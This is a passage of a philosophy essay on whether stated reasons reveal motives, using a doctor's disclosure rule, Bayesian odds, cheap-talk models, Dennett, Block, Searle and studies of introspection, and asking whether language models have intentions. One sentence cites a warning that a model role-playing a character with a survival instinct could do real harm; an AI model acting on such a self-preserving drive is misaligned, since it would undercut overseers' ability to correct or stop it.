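| The doctor explains that informed patients can plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| The doctor discloses a diagnosis when no lawsuit is possible | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 to 1 |

Odds of 6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.86. The citation doesn't change the odds because both doctors accept the rule and are equally likely to cite it. The explanation is weaker evidence than the conduct. If the inspector had started out thinking that defensive doctors outnumber the others by four to one, the same evidence would have given her odds of only 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6.

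Suppose the inspector is dealing with an imitator, who gives the patient-centred explanation with probability 0.8 whatever the motive. The explanation's likelihood ratio is then 1 instead of 2, so only the conduct changes the odds, which end at 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The imitator's words are the same as Adler's, so the inspector can't tell the two speakers apart by studying the words more closely. They differ in what they would have said with another motive. An imitator need not be lying. The ratio would also be 1 if Brandt sincerely believed he had adopted the rule for his patients, and so gave the explanation as readily as Adler.

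The inspector would have learned more from a different explanation than from the expected one. With the original figures, a doctor who wants patients to plan omits this reason with probability 0.2, and a doctor who fears lawsuits omits it with probability 0.6. That ratio is 1 to 3, so the omission is stronger evidence against the patient-centred motive than the explanation is for it. This is often true of creditable reasons, because nearly everyone who has one mentions it, and so do many people who don't have one.

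Multiplying the ratios assumes that once we know why Brandt has the rule, hearing him explain it tells us nothing more about whether he will disclose. This would be true if the motive caused both the explanation and the conduct, and nothing else connected them. But a doctor who has told an inspector how much he cares about his patients may feel obliged to behave accordingly. If that raised the chance that a defensive doctor would disclose from 0.3 to 0.45, the ratio for the conduct would be 2, and the final odds would be 4 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

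### When costless words carry information

Brandt loses nothing by saying that he cares about patients' plans, so why would he ever say it less often than Adler does? Economists study this kind of question with models of cheap talk, in which a message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Each does the best they can given how the other behaves, so the receiver allows for the sender's incentives to mislead.

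Wolitzky (2024) explains in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that such a game always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's message doesn't depend on what she knows. The receiver therefore ignores it, which gives her no reason to change it. In the inspector's calculation, every message would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Whether there is also a more informative equilibrium depends on how far the two sides want the same thing.

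For example, suppose a hospital wants to give each doctor as much independence as her concern for patients merits, on a scale from 0 to 1. All levels of merit are equally likely, and only the doctor knows hers. Each doctor wants 0.1 more than she merits, and both sides dislike an outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from the one they want. The hospital can't rely on doctors to report exact figures, because if it believed them, a doctor who merited 0.5 would claim 0.6. But doctors can report honestly in two broad categories. Those below 0.3 say "some concern" and those above it say "great concern," and the hospital gives each group the average its members merit, which is 0.15 for the first group and 0.65 for the second.

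No doctor gains by lying. A doctor at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either outcome, so she is indifferent between them. Doctors above 0.3 prefer the higher outcome, and those below it prefer the lower one. In general, if doctors want b more than they merit, the dividing line is at ½ − 2b. When b reaches ¼, the line reaches zero and the hospital can learn nothing from what doctors say. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain assumptions, communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

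Brandt's position with a patient is worse than this. The patient will either trust him or not, and he wants to be trusted whatever his motive. If some explanation made trust more likely, a doctor with either motive would give it, and it would no longer help the patient tell the motives apart. Wolitzky lists this as a case in which every equilibrium is uninformative. The imitator in the example is therefore to be expected. If a speaker can give any explanation without penalty and always wants approval, the model predicts a ratio of 1.

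With a different audience, Brandt might tell the truth. Suppose a colleague is covering for him over Christmas and asks why he has the rule, so that she can handle unusual cases as he would. He wants her to handle them correctly, so saying "So that nobody sues us" serves them both. When a sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. An observer who overhears both conversations should give the one with the colleague far more weight, even though Brandt gives up nothing by talking in either.

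Even a speaker who always wants approval can be informative about things that don't affect whether she gets it. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who only wants the buyer to buy one of them and doesn't care which. The buyer would learn nothing from her claim that both are excellent, but she has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a patient may learn nothing from Brandt's answer about whether his motive is creditable. But if he had adopted the rule for some creditable reason, he might have no incentive to misstate whether it was to let patients plan or to let them seek a second opinion. Wolitzky cautions that equilibria of this kind may be fragile, because even a small preference could decide which message an otherwise indifferent speaker sends.

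Outside the model, lying often has drawbacks for the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. Brandt may be somewhere in between, disliking lies enough to tell this one only half as often as Adler tells the truth. That would account for the original figures of 0.4 and 0.8, but to use them the inspector would have to know something about how much Brandt dislikes lying.

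### When an explanation beats a citation

An agent who explains a rule has usually cited it too, so the explanation matters only for what it adds to the citation the observer has already heard. The probability that Adler gives the explanation is already 0.8 and can't rise much, so most of any improvement in the likelihood ratio has to come from Brandt being less likely to give it. This can happen in two ways.

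A justification is stronger evidence of a motive when it would be harder to produce without that motive. Brandt could easily say "so that patients can plan" whatever his motive. It would be harder for him to show an inspector a letter arguing that patients need time to plan, written before the hospital's lawsuit, because he would need to have made the argument then. A detailed account of how the rule has affected particular patients falls between the two, since someone who had never thought about their plans would have to invent it. The difficulty also depends on the speaker. A language model that has learnt how conscientious doctors talk might produce the detailed account as easily as the brief statement.

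An embarrassing explanation also passes this test. If Brandt tells the inspector that he adopted the rule to avoid lawsuits, she should probably believe him, because few doctors with a better motive would say so. Suppose that 30 per cent of defensive doctors would admit it and 1 per cent of patient-centred doctors would say the same. The explanation then favours the defensive motive by 30 to 1, a far larger ratio than any in the table. Wolitzky makes a similar point about cheap talk: when senders want to seem better than they are, it is natural to think that the worst of them can credibly confess.

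The other way is for the explanation to commit the speaker to predictions that somebody can check. The rule predicts disclosure in every case, while Adler's explanation also has implications for cases where her motive and Brandt's would lead to different conduct. The inspector may learn a good deal from such cases, but she learns it from the conduct, which would have been evidence even if Adler had never explained herself. The explanation only helps the inspector choose which cases to examine, as Clara's did for Ben.

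The possibility of a check does not by itself strengthen the evidence the inspector already has. Carl Wellman made this point about other minds, in reply to critics who complained that nobody could ever directly confirm an inference from analogy. But the possibility of a check can make a statement stronger evidence if the speaker knows about it. If fear of exposure reduced the chance that a defensive doctor would give the patient-centred explanation from 0.4 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2 to 8 before anyone had checked a case.

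Fear of exposure could also lead Brandt to give the explanation and then behave accordingly in the cases he expects the inspector to examine, which would make his conduct there less informative. She would learn more from a case where he must give up what he is trying to protect to keep up the pretext, such as the patient with dementia and a litigious son. To act on Adler's reason there, Brandt would have to be willing to withhold the diagnosis and risk the lawsuit.

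## Whether there is a hidden state to reveal

Daniel Dennett thought that a person can have a motive without having a separate item inside him for his words to reveal or conceal. On his view, Brandt wants to avoid lawsuits if ascribing that desire to him is the best way to predict what he says and does. If he is right, the hospital inspector misunderstood motives when she assumed that the doctor in front of her had one of two, and that her only problem was that she couldn't see which. Other philosophers find Dennett's view incredible and reply that a machine could match all of Adler's words and conduct without intending anything. The dispute has practical consequences because language models can now produce Adler's explanation on request.

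### Prediction from the intentional stance

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of physics to a thing's composition. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as its maker intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

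Dennett offers rules of thumb for attributing beliefs and desires to an agent. We should assume that it believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available, and that it has basic desires such as survival, food and comfort. We then add a desire for whatever it believes will serve the basic ones. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. A man who watched someone load a gun, for example, would need a remarkable story to persuade anyone that he thought it was empty. We start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lower our expectations when it falls short.

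An observer could treat Brandt this way without asking him anything. Suppose he knows that his hospital lost a lawsuit over a withheld diagnosis and wants to keep his career. The observer would predict that he will tell the next patient about a bad scan, and become less forthcoming if patients lose the right to sue.

Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. Anything that behaves this way is a believer in the full sense, and its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. The same account applies to intentions.

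For Dennett, the intentional stance has to yield predictions that we didn't already have. This excludes a lectern, even though somebody could claim that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, wants to remain there, and therefore stays put. Everyone already knew that it would stay put, and the speaker made up the beliefs to fit. Similarly, an observer who invents a new motive for Brandt after each consultation, to fit what he has just done, has learnt nothing about him.

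### How a pattern can be real

Robert Nozick worried that, on this view, having a mind depends on who is looking. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of particles. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so perhaps stockbrokers would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians could predict exactly how a broker's fingers would move as he dialed to order 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. They would then have overlooked a real pattern that makes the intentional stance work, whether or not they choose to take it.

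Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a more exact test, based on Gregory Chaitin's mathematical definition of randomness. A pattern in data is real if some description that uses it is shorter than a complete list of the data, even if nobody has thought of that description. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so even this crude method saves space when there are fewer than about eighty strays.

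The description "Brandt discloses whenever silence could get him sued, with two exceptions last spring" is much shorter than a transcript of his consultations, and we can use it to predict what he will do in the next one. If his motive is a pattern of this kind, the explanation he gives a patient is one of the data points, and it counts for or against an interpretation of him along with his other words and actions. An observer who treated it as a view of a hidden state behind the rest of his behavior would misunderstand what she is looking for.

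Davidson's followers will ask how a pattern in Brandt's behaviour could cause any of that behaviour. Dennett maintains that beliefs do have effects on his account. A sign reading "Free Lunch" produces a certain belief in passers-by more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, so we can predict the size of the crowd far better from what people take the sign to mean than from the colour of its lettering. He thinks anyone who finds a regularity like this, and can test it by changing one thing and watching another, has found a cause. Strong realists want more, because they hold that beliefs are internal states that cause actions. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) argues that we have no sufficient reason to accept strong realism, or to think that everyday talk about beliefs assumes it.

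*Really Real Patterns* (2022) is sympathetic to the idea of real patterns but finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves. It proposes a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. In a clear case, a short computer program could do the interpreting. An account of Brandt that needed a new excuse for every patient would presumably do badly on this test too.

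### When words and conduct diverge

Dennett's view can easily account for a plain liar. Suppose Brandt tells patients that he wants them to be able to plan, tells a colleague that he wants to avoid lawsuits, and says nothing when nobody can sue. An observer who takes his words to patients at face value will predict only the first. If she instead supposes that he fears lawsuits and wants patients to trust him, she will predict all three. What he tells patients is therefore part of the pattern of behavior that shows it to be a pretext, and we can call it a lie without assuming that he silently admits his real motive to himself.

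Speech also changes what people want. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and hears the waiter ask how many. The customer had no number in mind, but if he has to name one and he keeps his word, he acquires an interest in getting exactly that many. His statement is excellent evidence of what he wants, but it also makes his desire more specific. Asking Adler why she adopted her rule may have the same effect. Perhaps she had only a general wish to treat patients decently, and settled on "so that they can plan" when she was asked. Moran would call this making up her mind. For Dennett it is a reason not to assume that her earlier motive was as precise as her answer.

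Dennett thinks that words often mislead us in this way, because a sentence can be more precise than the dispositions behind it may be. He distinguishes a person's beliefs, which show in everything she does, from her opinions, which are roughly bets on the truth of particular sentences. Brandt's opinion that he discloses for his patients' sake could be sincere, like Clara's commitment to her friendships, even if his conduct fits only a fear of being sued.

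Dennett thinks that when a self-deceived person's words and conduct conflict badly enough, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes or wants. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do. They interpret her differently, and each allows for a certain number of mistakes. If Brown correctly predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not, Jones can attribute his failure to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. If neither predicts better over the long run, and neither can improve his interpretation by studying his errors, Dennett says that no deeper fact makes one of them right.

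This affects the inspector's calculation because she assumed that exactly one of her two hypotheses was true. Suppose one colleague thinks that Brandt cares about patients and occasionally panics about lawyers, while another thinks that he fears lawyers and occasionally feels for a patient, and both predict him equally well. The inspector could still multiply her likelihood ratios and get odds of 6 to 1, even though there would be no fact about which hypothesis is true.

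Dennett still thinks that we can refute many interpretations by showing what wild stories their defenders must tell, and in *True Believers* he calls radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being "practically negligible". Jerry Fodor, by contrast, would expect a hidden fact even in the hard cases. He holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain that are rather like sentences in an inner language. Dennett suspects that some weakened version of this theory is true, but he insists that the pattern in behaviour would be real even if nobody found such structures.

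### Block's machine

Ned Block argued that behaviour could never be enough to establish intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a machine. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. Its answers would be as sensible as the programmers could make them, but because it only looks them up, Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

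If we ask this machine why one should never withhold a diagnosis, it might print Adler's answer. If we then ask about a patient with dementia, or a law that bars patients from suing, it will print whatever someone with Adler's motive would say. The questions that separate her from Brandt don't help here, because the programmers have anticipated them all. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal process that produces it. If he is right, an observer would have to open the machine to learn that it has no reasons of its own.

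One objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. If people could make only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a table covering twenty turns would need 10⁶⁰ entries, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block replied that he was attacking a definition, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. This seems right as an argument against a definition. If the machine existed, and the intentional stance predicted its conversation, Dennett would have to count it as a believer or add a condition about how it works.

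But the size of the table also explains why behaviour is good evidence about real systems. Dennett points out that making a system even ten per cent more capable tends to make it many times more complex inside. The brain copes despite being finite, so he infers that it uses compact general principles that extend to new cases. Anything that talks well about an unlimited range of subjects must also do something more sophisticated than look up whole conversations.

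An agent with general intelligence could still look up some of its answers. After twenty years, Brandt may have answered the question about his rule so often that he now does it without thinking of any patient. His justification would then be one of a few stored answers, even though he has general intelligence. So an observer who has ruled out Block's machine should still ask whether this particular answer is a stock one.

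### Meaning that depends on an interpreter

John Searle thought a program could do far more than consult a table and still understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back fluent answers, but Searle knows no Chinese and learns none. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too only follows rules for handling symbols.

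Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, draws on Searle to distinguish intrinsic from derived intentionality. When someone looks into the yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard," her thought has intrinsic intentionality. It means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's display of 22°C has derived intentionality. It is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. If computers have only derived intentionality, then a computer's output about patients' plans is about patients only because people interpret it that way.

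Dennett thinks the difference between thermostats and people is one of degree. His example is a simple thermostat, which has a state we might call the belief that the boiler is on. That state concerns the boiler only because someone has connected the thermostat to it. Someone else could attach the same device to a water tank and make it regulate the water level. Engineers could then give it a camera that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs the device could do without alteration, until only one interpretation of its states was practical. Dennett sees no point along the way where real meaning begins, and he thinks people are much further along.

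Searle considered a robot with cameras and motors, but it did not change his mind, because the man in the room could handle the symbols from the cameras without knowing where they came from. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a system can have all the right connections to the world and still lack something. If it can, outsiders face a worse difficulty than any that Brandt poses, because they could not tell from the system's conduct whether anything was missing.

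Searle's distinction also cannot help an observer tell whether Brandt or Adler is sincere. Both doctors have intrinsic intentionality, so if Searle is right, the distinction separates them from a machine. But Brandt's pretext is as meaningful to him as Adler's sincere answer is to her.

Deborah Johnson reached a similar conclusion about machines from the theory of action. *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) starts from a standard account of the behaviour for which we hold people morally responsible. Like Davidson's theory, this account requires that an agent's beliefs and desires cause what it does. It also requires that the action affect someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson granted that computers' behaviour can affect people, but she denied that computers have mental states. Even if we called some of their states mental, she argued, they would lack the intendings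 to act that come from an agent's freedom.

Johnson argues that computers intend nothing but are not neutral tools, because designers build their own aims into a system, users add theirs, and these aims direct its behaviour. A patient who reads a creditable explanation on a hospital's screen should therefore ask what the designers and the hospital wanted. This is good advice whether or not machines have minds, but it is harder to follow when the system has learnt its answers from a vast body of text, because there may be no designer who chose that explanation. Johnson's claim that artefacts have no mental states would not persuade Dennett, who would ask how well we can predict their behaviour by supposing that they do.

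### Beliefs and intentions in language models

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to tell patients their results, and when a patient asks why it never holds anything back, it outputs Adler's explanation word for word. Keshet denies that the model could have committed itself to the rule. He is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which he thinks only an agent that can commit itself can have. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own, and Keshet argues that language models can't meet either condition. A model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one, so running it again may produce a different sentence. Keshet attributes this variation to chance rather than choice, because nothing in the process endorses one result over another. A model may produce an argument for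 keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in the next, and he thinks it can't reconcile the two.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But an operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and that wouldn't settle whether the model has intentions. His claims about training matter more. He argues that training rewards a model for capturing statistical regularities in language, not for grasping meaning or truth, and that sampling plays no part in training. This describes the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) note in *Artificial Persons* that developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model typically generates its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

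The inference that models lack beliefs because they are trained only to predict text is also doubtful. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet we have beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a similar argument by Levinstein and Herrmann. Accurate beliefs about the world help people plan a journey from Prague to Toronto, and accurate internal representations might likewise help a model predict text, even if nobody trained it to have them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore regard whether models have beliefs as "largely an empirical matter".

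Some of the evidence comes from studies of models' internal states. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when researchers altered that representation. Other researchers have found representations of places and dates in language models. Freire and colleagues caution that researchers may be able to read information from a model's internal states even if the model doesn't use it. The Othello result is less open to this concern because the researchers altered the representation as well as reading it.

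In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein drew on such findings to argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. These theories variously require an internal state to carry information about its object, have the right causal link to it, share its structure, or have the function of representing it. But beliefs and desires also have to guide action, so Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether models have stable dispositions to act. They found some favourable evidence, especially from games of strategy, but judged it inconclusive. A model could therefore represent patients and their plans very well without having any lasting aim that concerns them.

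List offers a way to investigate a system's aims. Like Dennett, he asks whether we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent. But he takes success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He also requires that an intention make a difference to what the agent does. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" causes him to raise his arm only if he would not have raised it without that intention, and would have raised it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. He thinks a system's goals could pass this test even though the system runs on an algorithm, as ours can even though we run on neurons.

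List's standard is stricter than Dennett's in one respect. List sees no need to say that a chess computer or a thermostat makes choices, because we can explain both without mentioning choice. He would take the case for agency more seriously if an artificial system were too complex to explain that way. This standard looks vulnerable to the point about the Martians, since a system could lose its apparent agency once engineers understood it better. List's best answer is probably his causal test, because whether a goal makes a difference doesn't depend on how much the engineers know.

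Freire and colleagues are more sceptical, and conclude that there is no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people ascribe to them. They report disagreement even about whether models intend to communicate. Carlos Montemayor argued that GPT-3, an early language model, had no such intention because it had no goals in communicating and couldn't take part in a joint activity. Attah replies that a model may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, which requires only some freedom within a system of choices.

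Freire and colleagues also describe the intentional stance as a useful strategy with no implications about what a system is really like. This fits Dennett's early work, where he calls some computers intentional systems while setting aside whether they "really" have beliefs (quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011). But it doesn't fit *True Believers*, where he says that anything the stance predicts well enough is a believer in the fullest sense. So a sceptic who accepts that the stance works well for language models can't cite the later Dennett for the claim that they only seem to have beliefs.

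She can deny that the intentional stance works well enough. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a post on an internet forum, defends applying the stance to language models because experimenters already describe them in its terms. One reader replied that the stance fails when models hallucinate, stating falsehoods that no sensible agent in their position would believe. Dennett could respect this objection, because anyone can count the failed predictions, and the count may differ between models.

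### Characters and principles

If a chatbot has beliefs, they may belong to the character it plays rather than to the underlying model, so the model's inconsistency may not rule them out. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), suggest that a chatbot plays a character and that the underlying model can play many. In one of their examples, a chatbot is asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, and the user eventually gives up and asks what it was. If the user then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

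On this account, the hospital's assistant plays a conscientious doctor, and its explanation is what such a character would say. A human actor playing Adler has aims of his own, such as getting paid, but Shanahan and colleagues don't think the model has a secret agenda behind its characters. If they are right, the explanation is neither sincere like Adler's nor a pretext like Brandt's. This position may not be stable, though. If the assistant played the same character in every conversation and in everything it did, Dennett would see no difference between playing a character with certain aims and having those aims. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do real harm.

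A further problem arises when a machine explains why it *adopted* a principle. Discussing whether machines could be persons, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say they think a system could have a sense of justice and a conception of the good without being conscious. But they think these capacities belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life, and they don't believe current systems have them. Adopting a principle also requires persisting over time. Adler decided on her rule once and has lived by it since. If the assistant starts afresh with each patient, it never made such a decision, even if it has intentions during the conversation. The true answer to "Why did you adopt that rule?" would then describe how its developers trained it, and an answer that begins "So that patients can…" would give a reason for a choice the system never made.

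### What would show that the intention is missing

The assistant says it wants patients to be able to plan, and its explanation sounds sincere. For Dennett, the assistant's further behaviour could show that the explanation is empty, but no hidden fact behind that behaviour could. On his view, if assuming this aim does not help people predict what else the assistant does, the assistant does not have it. An outsider can collect this evidence by watching what the assistant does when telling a patient something would not help her plan.

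Block would want to know whether the system worked the answer out or retrieved a stored one. List would look for a state that represents the aim and affects what the system does. If engineers removed every trace of a concern with patients' plans and the assistant still disclosed results exactly as before, the stated aim was not its reason for disclosing them. Goldstein and Levinstein would also ask whether the aim guides the system across different situations. Shanahan and colleagues would check whether the assistant gives a different reason each time someone regenerates its answer, as a language model can name a different object each time in twenty questions. Outsiders can run that check, but they would need access to the system's internals to look for stored answers or alter internal states.

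Searle and Keshet would say that a system lacks the intention if its states mean nothing to the system itself. Neither offers a behavioral test for this, and Keshet relies on how models work and how developers train them. Johnson holds that computers have no mental states and no freedom, so for her no computer can have intentions. Before reading the explanation, an observer who agrees with her already assigns zero probability to the hypothesis that the machine intends something, and no likelihood ratio can raise that.

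All of them accept that Brandt has intentions, so in his case the dispute matters only if his words and conduct support two interpretations equally well. Dennett would then say there is no fact about why Brandt adopted his rule. Fodor would say there may be one, and that we would have to look for it in Brandt's brain.

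## Whether people know why they hold their principles

So far, Brandt has known what he wanted from his rule, whatever he told his patients. But he might sincerely believe that he adopted it for their sake and be wrong. His explanation would then be a rationalisation, a reason supplied afterwards for something that had another cause. An observer who was sure that Brandt was honest still wouldn't know why he adopted the rule. Philosophers have long suspected that people mistake their own motives in this way, and psychologists have designed experiments to detect it.

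### Kant on covert incentives

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, 4:407), Kant imagines a person who examines her motives for a costly good deed and finds nothing except duty that could have been strong enough to move her. He thinks she still can't be certain that duty did move her, because the real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love. He says people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have, and concludes that however hard we examine ourselves, we never get "entirely behind our covert incentives."

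Scholars call this the Opacity Thesis. Halper's *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* explains why the thesis is hard to reconcile with Kant's claims that we have a duty to know ourselves and that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

Anastasia Berg argues in *Kant on moral self-opacity* (2020) that Kant did not think it impossible to know our motives, though she accepts that he saw self-opacity everywhere. On his account, someone who acts from duty is conscious of the moral law as she acts. If the law could move her without her being able to know it, she wouldn't be acting from duty in his sense. Berg traces the opacity of bad actions to their end, the agent's own happiness, which is so indefinite that people who pursue it can't form a clear idea of what they are doing.

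Halper replies that acting while conscious of a principle is different from being conscious that the principle produced the action. Adler can have her duty in mind and feel respect for it as she discloses a diagnosis, while the prospect of her patient's gratitude is what moves her. This is Davidson's point about "because", applied to the agent's view of herself.

Halper's reading is nearly the opposite of Berg's. In his view, Kant denies only that we can know we have acted from duty, and Halper knows of no passage in which Kant denies that we can know we have failed to. On this reading, Brandt could find out that he adopted his rule from fear of lawsuits, unless he was deceiving himself, but Adler could never be certain that she adopted hers from duty.

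Even the sceptical reading of Kant is compatible with a good deal of ordinary self-knowledge. He denies that we can be completely certain of our motives, but a hospital inspector needs only a probable answer. He is also asking whether duty alone moved someone, which is harder to establish than whether Adler wanted her patients to be able to plan. His argument would apply equally to people who were nearly always right about their motives, so it doesn't show how often people are wrong.

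### Reports of what influenced us

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, someone who explains why she did something names a cause that seems plausible given her beliefs about what usually makes people do such things, rather than remembering how she decided. Sometimes the plausible cause is the real one and her explanation is right, but then an observer with the same beliefs about people could have guessed it without asking her.

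Much of their evidence came from older experiments that had changed people's behaviour by changing how they saw their situation. In one, by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, participants took painful electric shocks while doing a learning task, and the experimenter then asked them to repeat it. Some heard that the research was very important, while others heard little more than that the experimenter was curious. Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and showed weaker skin responses to the shocks, as if they had decided that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they didn't report significantly less pain.

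In most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, behaviour changed in this way but people's reports of their feelings did not. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the original investigators whether participants whose behaviour changed more had reported a larger change in feeling. Only three investigators still had the data, and all three found correlations close to zero. That is thin support for such a general claim, and it concerns feelings such as pain and fear more than reasons.

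An experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell bears more directly on principles. People who write an essay against their own opinion, believing they chose to freely, tend to move towards the opinion they argued for. Bem and McConnell asked such people what they thought now and what they had thought a week earlier. Their opinions had changed substantially, but they reported having held the new ones all along. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. Someone in this position can correctly report what she now believes but can't correctly explain how she came to believe it, because she doesn't know that she has changed her mind.

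In the best-known case in Nisbett and Wilson's article, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on this case have misidentified what introspection is supposed to tell us about. This reply seems defensible. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its finer knit may be reporting accurately what she had in mind. The position of the stockings is an explanatory reason for her choice, but not her motivating reason. Her belief about the knit is false, but she may still have acted on it, as Othello acted on his false belief about Desdemona.

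This defense is harder to make when people explain a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, studied such explanations using a method they call choice blindness. A participant says which of two photographed faces is more attractive. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give her the other photograph and asks why she chose it. Most people miss most of the swaps and go on to explain the choice. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between the words people used about real choices and those they used about swapped ones.

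A listener couldn't have told from the wording which explanations were invented. But this doesn't show that people also invented their explanations of the real choices, because a true account and an invented one can use the same words, as Adler and an imitator do.

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) later adapted the method to moral opinions. Participants rated statements in a paper survey, and a trick page then reversed two of them. When participants reviewed their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Some of the statements were general moral principles, so people can apparently cite and defend a principle they have just rejected. Some participants may have had no firm opinion, in which case their arguments didn't misreport a settled view, but a listener would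 probably have assumed they had one.

### Principles people follow but cannot state

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested whether people can state the principles that their verdicts follow. The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In one story, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people further along the track. In the other, Evan does the same thing by pulling a lever that drops the man from the bridge. Participants judged Frank's act worse, which fits what the researchers call the contact principle, that harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without contact.

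Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Evan needs the man's body to slow the boxcar, whereas Dennis's plan would work just as well if nobody fell. Participants judged Evan's act worse, in line with the intention principle, which holds that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. A third principle, the action principle, holds that causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act, as Jeff does when he leaves alone a lever that would have stopped the man from falling.

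The 332 participants rated all the stories online. They then saw some pairs of their own verdicts side by side and tried to justify the difference. Coders classified 526 of these justifications, counting one as sufficient if it named any difference between the stories that could account for the verdicts. A justification could fall into more than one category.

| Share of justifications that… | Action principle | Contact principle | Intention principle |
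|---|---|---|---|
| were sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| expressed uncertainty about how to justify the verdicts | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| blamed a slip or assumed facts that were not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

People's verdicts followed the intention principle, but fewer than a third of their justifications gave an adequate basis for them. Some people said they must have clicked the wrong button. Cushman and colleagues doubt that all of these were slips, because they had built these stories in the same way as the ones about action, so people had no more reason to make mistakes with them. They think some participants couldn't justify their verdicts and made up an excuse. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) investigated the same principle with a large web sample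 and again reported a gap between people's judgments and their justifications.

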